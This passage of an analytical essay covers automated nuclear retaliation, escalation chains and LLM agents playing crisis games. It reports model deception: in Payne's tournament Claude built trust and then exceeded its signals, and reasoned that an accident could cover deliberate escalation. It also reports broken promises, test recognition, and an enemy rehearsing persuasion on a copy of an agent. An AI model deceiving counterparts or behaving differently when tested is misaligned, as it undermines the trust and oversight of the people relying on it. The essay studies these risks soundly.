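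Keeping the threshold for retaliation vague may make an opponent stay further from it, but an opponent that has to fight near the threshold can only guess where it is. If each of 20 planned targets has a 1% chance of being on the other side's hidden list of triggers, attacking all 20 has an 18% chance of triggering automated retaliation. Some analysts cited by Barrett want each side to state its thresholds clearly. That would prevent misunderstandings, but it would also tell an opponent how much it could do without triggering retaliation.

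### A false trigger that becomes a real attack

During a tense week, a software fault cuts the link between A's leaders and their command post. Minutes later, a large meteor explodes over A's capital. A's machine is set to launch when the link is broken and it detects signs of a nuclear explosion. Both conditions are now met, so it launches at B. B's machine, working correctly, detects real nuclear explosions in B's cities and retaliates.

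Better sensors would not help B, because B's machine has made no mistake. An override might help if B's leaders survived and learned in time that the attack was an accident, but they would have to believe the attacking government's apology while its missiles were still landing.

Suppose each machine has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger each year, and any false trigger leads to war. If only A has a machine, the chance of an accidental war over 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. Owning a machine doesn't protect a state from the other machine's errors, so if both states have one, either machine can start the war. The exponent is then 60, and the chance is about 6%.

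A rate of 0.1% is well below the 0.4% at which a single machine stopped being worthwhile for its owner in the earlier example. If both states accepted 0.4%, the chance of accidental war over 30 years would be 21%. The break-even rate also excludes the harm to the rival, whose cities a mistaken launch would hit first. Two governments can therefore each calculate correctly and still accept far more risk than they would if each counted the other's losses.

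### Deception by a third party

State C has no nuclear weapons and wants A and B to ruin each other. It has planted malicious software in the network that carries A's sensor data. During a dispute between A and B, C sends A's machine false seismic and radiation readings and cuts its link to A's leaders. A's machine launches nuclear weapons at B, and B's machine retaliates with its own.

Keeping a network off the internet only partly protects it. Barrett recalls that in 2008 a foreign intelligence agency used an infected flash drive to get into classified American military systems.

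Backup sensors help little against deception, because an attacker who controls them all can make them fail together and can wait for a crisis to do it.

In Barrett's scenario for Perimeter, Russia's leaders secretly activate the system during a crisis. Two days later, terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Washington, and a second bomb explodes in the Moscow region two minutes later. Perimeter's sensors detect the Moscow explosion, which also cuts the bunker's link to headquarters. The officer inside feels the blast and has an hour during which he can launch, with no further information. News of the Washington bomb would have given him strong reason to doubt that the United States was attacking, but he has no way of hearing it.

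Barrett sets out the necessary events in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events must occur together to cause an accident and which can substitute for one another. For a mistaken launch through Perimeter, it requires all of the following:

- Russia has a working Perimeter system.
- Russia's leaders believe they are in a crisis or a conventional war with the United States, and activate it.
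- Something near Moscow resembles a nuclear explosion, such as a meteor or a terrorist bomb.
- Command communications fail at about the same time, because of a technical accident, crime or a cyberattack.
- The operator lets the launch go ahead.

The tree has no probabilities, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a crisis occurs once every 20 years, Russia activates Perimeter in half of them, the false evidence appears in 1% of those cases, and the operator accepts it half the time. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about one in 8,000 a year, or one in 4,000 without the operator. Barrett adds that infrequent crises would offer little protection if Russia left the system on in calm periods.

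Meteors contribute almost nothing to this risk. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one will explode within 50 kilometres of Moscow about once in 8,000 years, and it would still have to coincide with a communications failure. A nuclear bomb in Moscow is far more dangerous because the explosion could also cause the communications failure. An earlier study Barrett worked on found that nuclear terrorism was less likely than other events to cause a false alarm in early-warning systems. That is only partly reassuring, because those systems detect missiles, while Perimeter detects explosions.

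### Alerts that feed each other

Forces usually go on alert before they launch anything, so a dangerous chain can begin with an event much less serious than a false trigger. Suppose A raises its alert level by mistake. B notices and raises its own with probability *r*. A then responds to B's alert with the same probability, and so on. The chance of at least five further steps is *r*⁵.

| Chance that an alert provokes a counter-alert (*r*) | Average number of further steps | Chance of at least five further steps |
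|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 59% |

Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes a chain of five steps 19 times as likely.

The political scientist Paul Bracken warned of such chains in a 1983 book on nuclear command. *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay adapted from the book, argues that American and Soviet forces had in some respects become a single system. Each side's sensors quickly picked up the other's precautions, and each precaution could look like a threat.

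In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show that it had noticed. In a crisis, that could have looked like preparation for an attack, but the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. The episode shows that the two sides' forces reacted to each other, but also that such a chain of reactions can de-escalate, which the simple model does not allow.

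Bracken expected such restraint to become harder as alert levels rose, because going on alert removes some of the checks that normally dampen a reaction. If *r* is 0.5 at the first step and rises by 0.1 at each later one, the chance of five steps is 15%, compared with 3% if it stays at 0.5. Even in peacetime, the effects of one error could spread widely within one side's forces. In 1979, an operator's mistake produced a false report of attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher level of alert.

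An alert may also provoke more than one response. Suppose the other side's bombers, submarines and land-based missiles each respond independently to 40% of alerts. Each alert then produces 1.2 further alerts on average. When this average is above one, some chains of alerts keep growing until something outside the rules stops them. In this example, 44% of chains would keep growing. Adding countries creates more pairs in which this can happen. *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (Bracken, 2019) considers the command systems of at least 18 countries, half of them nuclear powers. Nine countries form 36 pairs, and 18 form 153.

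Once such a war began, it might be hard to stop. Bracken argued in his 1983 book, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, that if America's national leaders could no longer act, the Soviet Union would have to negotiate a ceasefire with five separate military commands.

### Two pricing rules on Amazon

Two booksellers provided a harmless example of escalation caused by fixed rules. In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen checked the prices every day and worked out what was happening.

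Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the second seller set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Both rules made commercial sense. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second did not own the book and needed to charge enough to buy a copy if someone ordered one.

The product of the two factors is about 1.268, so prices rose by nearly 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second seller's rule then lowered its price to $134.97.

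Neither seller was trying to raise prices without limit, and neither rule would have looked alarming on its own. The same is true of two armed forces that each want to be slightly readier than the other. A price ceiling would have stopped the spiral early, and an alert system can have a similar limit, such as a level that no machine may pass without a person's approval. But the sellers had weeks to notice their mistake and could undo it without harm by resetting the price to $106.23, while a missile launch cannot be undone.

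### What a person who refuses can do

If people refuse to respond to some fraction *h* of alerts, *r* falls to *r*(1 − *h*). The reduction applies at every step, so even occasional refusals have a large effect on a long chain. Starting from an *r* of 0.9:

| Share of alerts that people refuse to answer | New value of *r* | Chance of at least five further steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 59% |
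| 10% | 0.81 | 35% |
| 25% | 0.68 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 2% |

One side can achieve much of this reduction alone. If A raised the first alert and only B's officers refuse a quarter of the time, the chance of five steps falls to 25%. These figures assume that refusals are independent.

According to Podvig's study, the mistaken Soviet command mentioned earlier was an order to go on combat alert, which a technical fault sent to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces in the mid-1970s. All but one division recognised the mistake and ignored the order. Yarynich called it a preliminary command, but Podvig explains that it only raised the alert level and was not the leadership's preliminary command.

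Even if each of 30 officers has only a one in 30 chance of obeying an order, there is a 64% chance that at least one will obey. The other side may notice even one division going on alert, and if the order had been to launch, one would have been enough to start a war. People are a much stronger safeguard when several must agree than when any one can act alone.

The best-known refusal came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet computer indicated that a satellite had detected one American missile launch and then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. The visual display showed no launch, and he doubted that the United States would attack without warning or with so few missiles. The warning system was also new and known to make mistakes. Investigators reportedly found that software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

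Podvig thinks accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger somewhat. Senior officers would probably have recognised the error without him, and there is no evidence that the General Staff was considering a response. At most, the alarm could have led to a preliminary command. Podvig takes a similar view of the scientific rocket launched from Norway in January 1995. Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear command terminal during the incident, but Podvig finds strong reasons to doubt it.

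A less famous false alarm shows why the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions mattered. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Soviet Far East was demonstrating his equipment to a visiting party official. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre. The army command centre cancelled it only about seven minutes before the projected impact, so a machine set to launch ten minutes before impact would already have fired at China.

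These incidents are good evidence that people catch errors in peacetime. We can learn little from them about how two sides respond to each other, because no foreign state also went on alert in any of them. Soviet officers also expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which made it easier to dismiss an alarm on a quiet day.

### The mobilisations of 1914

In July 1914 the European powers responded to each other, and people gave all the orders. Bracken observes that there were no accidents in the usual sense, because everything worked as its planners intended. He compares the mobilisations to ratchets, which could move Europe towards war but not back.

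The war plans made it dangerous to wait. Germany intended to defeat France before Russia had fully mobilised, so each day of Russian preparation weakened Germany's position. Germany also needed to seize Liège, a Belgian fortress that controlled a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare their defences, so mobilising meant going to war. Russia's head of mobilisation planning objected to a partial mobilisation against Austria alone because it would disrupt a full one later. The New York Review of Books quotes a Russian general of the time saying that once someone presses the button, "the whole state begins to function automatically".

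Van Evera (1984) found that governments detected most of each other's secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in a day or two. Russia ordered full mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July 1914. Germany had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. France's commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day it delayed answering German preparations. Van Evera nevertheless concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

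Historians still disagree about whether military plans overwhelmed the politicians. In the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts as "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut off negotiations that might have succeeded. But he adds that military measures had made governments take negotiation seriously in the first place. In the early hours of 30 July, after learning that Russia had partially mobilised, Germany's chancellor began pressing Austria to accept a settlement. The partial mobilisation made the threat of war believable, but it also left less time to negotiate.

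Dale Copeland replied that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, so the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. If he is right, 1914 is not an example of a war that neither side wanted. The plans were also less fixed than a machine. *War Planning*, a book on the powers' preparations, describes anxious and poorly informed officials who sometimes improvised major changes at the last minute.

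The evidence therefore shows that plans which punish delay can keep *r* high even when people make the decision at every step, though it doesn't show that timetables started the war by themselves. Relying too heavily on an officer to refuse is risky, because he will refuse less often if he believes that waiting will lose the war. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the story of a war caused by inflexible timetables mistaken, but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis. A leader who believes that alerts can run out of control has a reason to stop the escalation early.

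### Whether good engineering makes lock-in remote

A defender of automation can reply that careful design makes all of this very unlikely. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. A system could be set to trigger only if different kinds of sensor confirmed explosions at several sites and communications were also lost. Even under the cruder conditions in the fault tree, the estimated rate was only one mistaken launch in 8,000 years. Bracken himself notes that American commands dealt safely with about 1,500 false alarms from 1979 to 1982, and he thinks extra checks have made war from a single failure much less likely.

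In peacetime this is a strong argument, though not a conclusive one. The Soviet target covered launches that nobody had authorised, but not launches by a system following its instructions on false evidence. Such targets can also be badly wrong. Bracken recalls that nuclear-power experts used to say a person was far more likely to be hit by a meteor than to see a major reactor accident, a comparison that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl discredited. Past alarms may show that the safeguards work, or only that they have not failed yet. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by the Hudson Institute, calls this problem "the catch 22 of close calls". A record of 1,500 harmless alarms is statistically compatible with a one-in-500 chance of any alarm leading to disaster.

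More seriously, a crisis can lower the threshold on both sides at once. Barrett's fault tree for early-warning systems shows one way this happens. In calm periods, only fairly serious alarms can reach national leaders, but in a crisis minor ones also count if staff cannot explain them before leaders have to decide. Suppose there are two serious alarms and 100 minor ones a year. If a crisis leaves a tenth of the minor ones unexplained, the rate of alarms that matter rises from 2 to 12 a year.

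Unrelated events can also seem to confirm each other. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders in Europe heard that unidentified jets were over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters were over Syria, a British bomber had been shot down and the Soviet fleet was leaving the Black Sea. A senior American officer reportedly feared these reports might set off NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. According to Bracken, the jets were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

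It is rational to take weaker evidence more seriously in a crisis. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at any other time. If the chance of an attack that day was one in a million before the alarm, it is about 0.1% afterwards. If a crisis had already raised the chance to one in 1,000, it is about 50% afterwards. Petrov's doubt that an attack would come without warning would have carried much less weight in such a crisis. But part of each side's fear comes from seeing the other on alert, so both can become more afraid even if neither intends to attack.

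Aambø models a retaliation system with four independent voters. Suppose each side has such a system and faces ten ambiguous incidents in a crisis. The chance that at least one side retaliates by mistake is about 1% if retaliation requires three votes, and about 25% if both sides lower the requirement to two.

A government could build a machine whose threshold nobody can change in a crisis. But its leaders would then have to accept a greater chance of missing a real attack when they most feared one. They also could not reliably tell whether their rival had changed its own threshold.

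## Fixed rules and reasoning AI agents as retaliators

A government that distrusts a fixed threshold could give the decision to an AI agent instead. The agent would be a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text, instructed to assess the evidence and act on it. It might notice, as Petrov did, that a real attack would look different from the one reported. But the doomsday-machine argument depends on a machine that does not reconsider, and an agent that can judge the evidence can also judge whether retaliation is still worthwhile.

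### Why the kind of machine matters

An enemy can deceive Kahn's imaginary computer but cannot persuade it to act differently. An AI agent that weighs consequences is in the same position as Kavka's leader, and may see no point in launching once the attack has happened. An enemy who expects this has no more to fear from the agent than from a human leader with the same values.

The enemy can also try to persuade the agent not to retaliate. He might call the attack an accident, offer a ceasefire, or threaten to destroy the surviving cities if the agent launches, and some of this might be true. But by the arithmetic used earlier for overrides, he would risk an attack only if he expected persuasion to work more than about 91% of the time. To defy a claim to an island, he would have to expect it to work more than about 82% of the time.

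An enemy with a copy of the agent could reach those levels by rehearsing. If one message in a hundred would reliably stop the agent, trying 300 different messages on the copy would give him a 95% chance of finding one that works. Rehearsing on a copy of Kahn's computer would teach him to stop at four bombs, but not how to drop five without triggering retaliation. The designers could block all outside messages, but then the agent could not receive a genuine apology, and it might still decide against launching on its own.

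They could instead train the agent to retaliate regardless of what it concludes about the consequences. This amounts to Kavka's self-corruption applied to a machine, and it restores both the credibility and the danger. Training can shape how an agent responds to threats, at least in tests. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares four ways of making a model respond to one kind of threat exactly as it would to another kind. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure built around the model worked about equally well. But those agents were receiving threats rather than carrying them out, and consistent answers in test scenarios are weak evidence that an agent would launch missiles after a real attack.

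A trained agent could also enforce demands whose violation no sensor can measure, such as "stop encroaching on our waters". That would make it harder for an opponent to advance by small steps. It would also let a state automate more kinds of demands, and two agents could sincerely disagree about whether a state had violated one.

A reasoning agent can have a program carry out its commitment. In the games of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each model submits a program instead of choosing an action, and both sides exchange code before play. Once the program is running, arguments addressed to the model that wrote it have no effect. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has LLM agents negotiate contracts in a trading game. Some contracts become code, while others stay in ordinary language and a judge model interprets them when they fall due. The ordinary-language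 contracts can cover cases that the parties did not foresee, but the judge is itself a reasoning agent and could be persuaded.

### What a revisable commitment is worth

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) shows that a commitment may be worth little if the parties can renegotiate it. A seller decides whether to adapt its product for one buyer, who can then exploit the fact that the seller has already paid for the change. In games with plain-language rules and a firm option contract, the buyer paid the agreed price every time. When the parties could renegotiate, buyers offered nothing or next to nothing, as they did with no contract. One seller, run by the model Opus, wrote that "The $15k option doesn't bind" when it predicted this outcome.

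The sellers rarely punished the buyers for this. In games without a contract, Opus sellers rejected only 5 of 638 offers of zero. A retaliator that weighs consequences would fail in the same way, by accepting whatever is left once the harm is done. But a one-off sale is very different from a war, and models playing national leaders have done nearly the opposite.

### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

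In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear forces and the other had the larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and the fear of a first strike.

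On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, publicly signals what it intends to do, and then privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. There are 30 possible actions, each with a score that is hidden from the models. Complete surrender scores −95, a return to the starting positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, the first nuclear warnings 125, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450 and nuclear war against cities 1,000.

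Both sides act at the same time, and each sees the other's signal only afterwards, together with the action. A signal therefore cannot serve as a commitment, like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because the opponent learns of it too late and nothing holds the sender to it. It can only build or damage a reputation, or convey a conditional threat about later turns.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
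|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action more forceful than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action less forceful than the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average action without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

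### How often the models kept their word

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. Claude's record varied with the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time below a score of 200, but went further than it had announced 70% of the time between 200 and 500 and 60% of the time above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it later.

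The scoring accounts for part of the pattern. Payne counts a signal as kept if the action is within 50 points of it. That tolerance covers everything from a diplomatic protest to a border incursion near the bottom of the scale, but neighbouring options near the top are 50 to 150 points apart. Payne also sorts turns by the action taken, so a nuclear threat that Claude failed to carry out would appear among the low-level actions. An opponent therefore can't use his finding that Claude never bluffed above 500 to judge how likely Claude is to carry out a nuclear threat.

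Other experiments suggest that no model has one fixed level of honesty. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models played ten rounds of several games, and Llama broke 98% of its announcements in a game about sharing a restaurant bill but 10% in one about a shared resource. In a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) concludes that leading models easily break public promises when they benefit from it, but the researchers wrote the promises and assigned them to the models, which may not be as ready to break promises of their own.

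### Whether threats made opponents back down

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included warnings and threats as well as strikes. They did so 18% of the time at the tactical threshold, where a side used a nuclear weapon. The appendix gives 4 of 28 cases (14%) for that threshold, a difference of only one case if both figures cover the same turns. Conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") preceded de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases (27%), about the same rate as for nuclear-level actions overall. GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats, so the 27% mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model.

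Payne's models de-escalated only by using less force. None of them ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, and they chose to return to the starting positions only 45 times. Like Kokotajlo's consequentialists, they often bullied their opponents, but unlike the consequentialists, they never gave in.

The figures don't show whether threats work between AI agents, because Payne does not say how often opponents de-escalated after an ordinary conventional move. Nuclear threats helped if that rate was 10%, but backfired if it was 40%.

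The rules also favoured escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game, so answering a nuclear strike with restraint usually lost territory. Threats against cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne finds that models gained credibility by acting rather than signalling, a result these rules would partly produce.

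Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But Gemini playing itself reached that level on turn 1 despite low credibility, and two highly credible copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Payne's other explanation, that it matters what an actor is credibly committed to doing, fits these three games better, though three games cannot support a general rule.

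Reasoning also did not reliably contain accidents. The game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more forceful one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was a mistake. This happened in 86% of games. Claude reasoned in one case that an accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate escalation, and Gemini planned to benefit from seeming more reckless than it was. A human officer might do the same, but this is a poor trait in an agent that is supposed to improve on a fixed rule mainly by judging mistakes better.

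### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, and its use of nuclear weapons rose from 17% of games to all of them. When it was behind on the final turn of the race for minerals, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

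In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns while its regime was under threat, then chose several nuclear strikes on turn 19. An accident escalated these to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. All-out war occurred three times in the tournament. Twice an accident escalated GPT-5.2's choice, and once Gemini chose all-out war, on turn 4 of the first-strike scenario.

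Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more desperate. One included a warning that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and another included a statement that all options had to be considered. GPT-5.2's behavior may therefore have changed as much because of the threat of destruction as because of the deadline. Claude's average action hardly changed, which suggests that the effect depends on the model.

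Either explanation would make such an agent hard for a state to predict. Compellent threats need deadlines, so an agent's conduct in quiet periods may be a poor guide to what it will do when a demand is about to expire. A fixed rule behaves the same way from the first day to the last, unless its designers wrote a deadline into it.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give consistent advice. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a named state to choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and added sentences to some prompts, which produced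 9,514 prompts. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

Two Chinese models, ERNIE and GLM, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% and 23% of escalation answers, respectively. Almost all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never chose it. These figures cover many kinds of crisis, so they do not estimate how often a model would retaliate against a nuclear attack.

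Disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt matters more for a retaliator. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and this share ranged from 13% for Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers, so an operator could probably get steadier results. Taking a majority vote would help only partly, because a model that chooses a nuclear option in 30% of runs would still choose one in most of five independent runs 16% of the time.

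A model that retaliates only some of the time resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, but its odds depend on details of the prompt. A designer who programs a machine to retaliate with a 25% probability knows the odds and can keep them steady. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

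Added sentences had less influence than the choice of state. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences that told the models the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. The result shows that wording can affect some models' choices, but not how easily an enemy could talk a model out of retaliating, because the sentences pushed towards escalation and an enemy might prepare much stronger persuasion.

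### Chicken with a contract

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents dangerous situations as simple games, including 379 versions of Chicken. Each of 15 models read the two sides of every story separately and recommended an action for each, with no communication between them. On average, both sides swerved in 77% of cases. The rate was 97% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 27% for the small model Qwen3 8B. Selfish players of the Chicken game used earlier would both swerve 81% of the time, so the average is less reassuring than it sounds, although the payoffs in these stories differ.

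The researchers then told six of the models that the other party had signed a binding contract to swerve, with heavy penalties for breaking it. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38%. When the other party only sent a message saying it would swerve, mutual crashes rose to 26%.

A model that believes its opponent must swerve can go straight and win, as Kokotajlo's argument predicts. But Cobben and colleagues assured both models that the other had to swerve and then combined their answers, so neither was really bound. The crashes therefore don't show that the contract failed in the ordinary sense. They resemble what happens when two states each have false intelligence that the other is weak. They also suggest that models take a binding promise to yield more seriously than a non-binding one, and exploit it more.

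A commitment race depends on the opposite case, in which one side learns that the other can no longer swerve. The benchmark did not include this case. The experiments with negotiated contracts and renegotiable options let agents bind themselves, but in trade, where a broken deal costs money rather than causing a crash. They therefore do not show whether a model would yield to a machine it could see was committed, rush to bind itself first, or refuse to concede as Payne's leaders did.

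### From role-played crises to deployed systems

Some of a model's apparent character in a role-played crisis comes from its script. Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", and Payne compares this to Nixon's madman theory. But the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. The alliance scenario also included a warning that backing down would drive allies away, which may help explain why no model conceded. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave with another script.

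A model may also act differently if it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to search 2,666 records of reasoning for signs that a model had recognised the test, and found them in nine. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for five of the ten models checked, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, such as a restrained model turning to nuclear weapons under a deadline, but not how often a deployed system would do it. They also give governments reason not to rely on a few calm trials. Jensen and colleagues note that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare version they tested, and they have no human answers for comparison. Cobben's models gave advice in a single exchange and did not act for themselves. In Payne's game and the Chicken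 stories, a player always has something left to win. Neither tests the situation on which the doomsday-machine argument depends, in which a model has suffered a devastating attack and has nothing to gain by launching.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the models Payne tested and to the versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini in the other two studies. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro became unavailable before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their tests on them. A state that used such an agent would face the same turnover. Perimeter's basic conditions could stay the same for decades, but replacing one model with the next could unintentionally change how readily the system retaliates. Neither the owner nor the opponent could rely on the old model's behavior to predict the new one's.

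## Commitments designed not to collide

A reasoning agent may judge an alarm better than a fixed rule does, but it cannot help two states that have both committed to taking the same island. Four proposals would change the commitments themselves. One side can refuse to give way to early committers, each commitment can depend on the other, both sides can agree on a less harmful form of collision, or every commitment can take effect only after a delay. These proposals were designed for AI systems and abstract games, so the military versions here are adaptations.

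### Refusing to give way

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Kokotajlo by arguing that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when an opponent appears committed. His example is a game in which two players share $10 if the second accepts the first's proposal, and get nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky considers an even split fair. As the second player, he would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than proposing an even split. Committing to the demand earlier wouldn't help, because Yudkowsky would refuse it just as often regardless of who committed first.

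The same policy works in the island game. Suppose B considers an average payoff of 0 fair, which both sides get if they stay away or toss a coin for the island. If A binds itself to stand firm, B also stands firm slightly more than one time in eleven. A's expected payoff then falls just below 0, so A gains nothing by binding itself. As with the earlier threat to retaliate one time in eleven, the policy benefits B only if fewer than 55% of opponents are undeterred.

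Kokotajlo agreed with most of this, but replied that Yudkowsky's agent was not a consequentialist in his narrow sense. He thought agents worth calling rational would probably handle such situations well, but he was not confident that people would build such agents. Under standard theories of rational choice, a rational player makes the best response to whatever the opponent has done, so an agent that follows these theories yields to early committers. An AI system might also pick up this habit early and be caught in a race before it learned a better one. He later added, as a reason for optimism, that bullying is worthwhile only if most opponents give in. Where many resist, it leads to damaging fights and perhaps to an alliance against the bully.

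The main objection is that two agents can both follow Yudkowsky's policy and still disagree about what is fair. In the case of the two AI systems that went to war over the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, B proposes the Nash deal, which gives A 6 and B 10. A thinks B deserves only about 7.1, so it refuses slightly more than 29% of the time. If A instead proposes 7.1 each, B thinks A deserves only 6 and refuses about 16% of the time. A 16% or 29% chance of failure is much better than certain war, but it is still very high if failure means launching missiles.

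An opponent can also use the same policy against the agent by punishing any idea of fairness that differs from his own. Yudkowsky answers that a sound agent would not change its behaviour in response, so the opponent would gain nothing by trying. That holds for an opponent who is still choosing a policy, but one who has already committed cannot be deterred, and refusing him only causes the collision.

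The philosopher Derek Parfit described this problem in 1984. On a desert island, a man who always carries out his threats has enslaved another man and has a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. But if the bomber forgets this, demands a coconut and threatens to blow up the island, the freed man will refuse and both will die. Parfit thought it rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it, which is close to Lewis's view of nuclear retaliation. A policy of refusing threats is therefore useful until a rival switches on a machine without an override, after which it becomes dangerous.

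Two hostile militaries would have to convince each other beforehand that they would refuse unfair demands, and how often. Their past conduct would be little evidence of this, because a state that refuses one time in eleven still has a 39% chance of giving way in ten crises in a row, which would make its record identical to that of a state that never refuses. Each side would also need to know what the other sincerely considers fair, and both have reason to exaggerate.

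### Programs that read each other

A conditional commitment depends on what the other side has committed to. A simple example, from the Royal Swedish Academy, is a country that mobilises if and only if its neighbour does. The general version is a game between programs that can read each other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the idea to 1984. Moshe Tennenholtz developed it in 2004 as "program equilibrium", a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

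The standard example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and a player who switches to another program loses the other's cooperation.

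In the island game, the equivalent program yields to an exact copy of itself and stands firm against anything else. Two copies get 0 each. A side that submits "always stand firm" instead gets −10, so neither has reason to switch. But if one team of programmers adds a harmless comment to its code, the programs no longer match and the two states go to war. A safer version would stand firm against a different program just over one time in eleven, which is still enough to make aggression unprofitable. Two mismatched programs of this kind would go to war less than 1% of the time.

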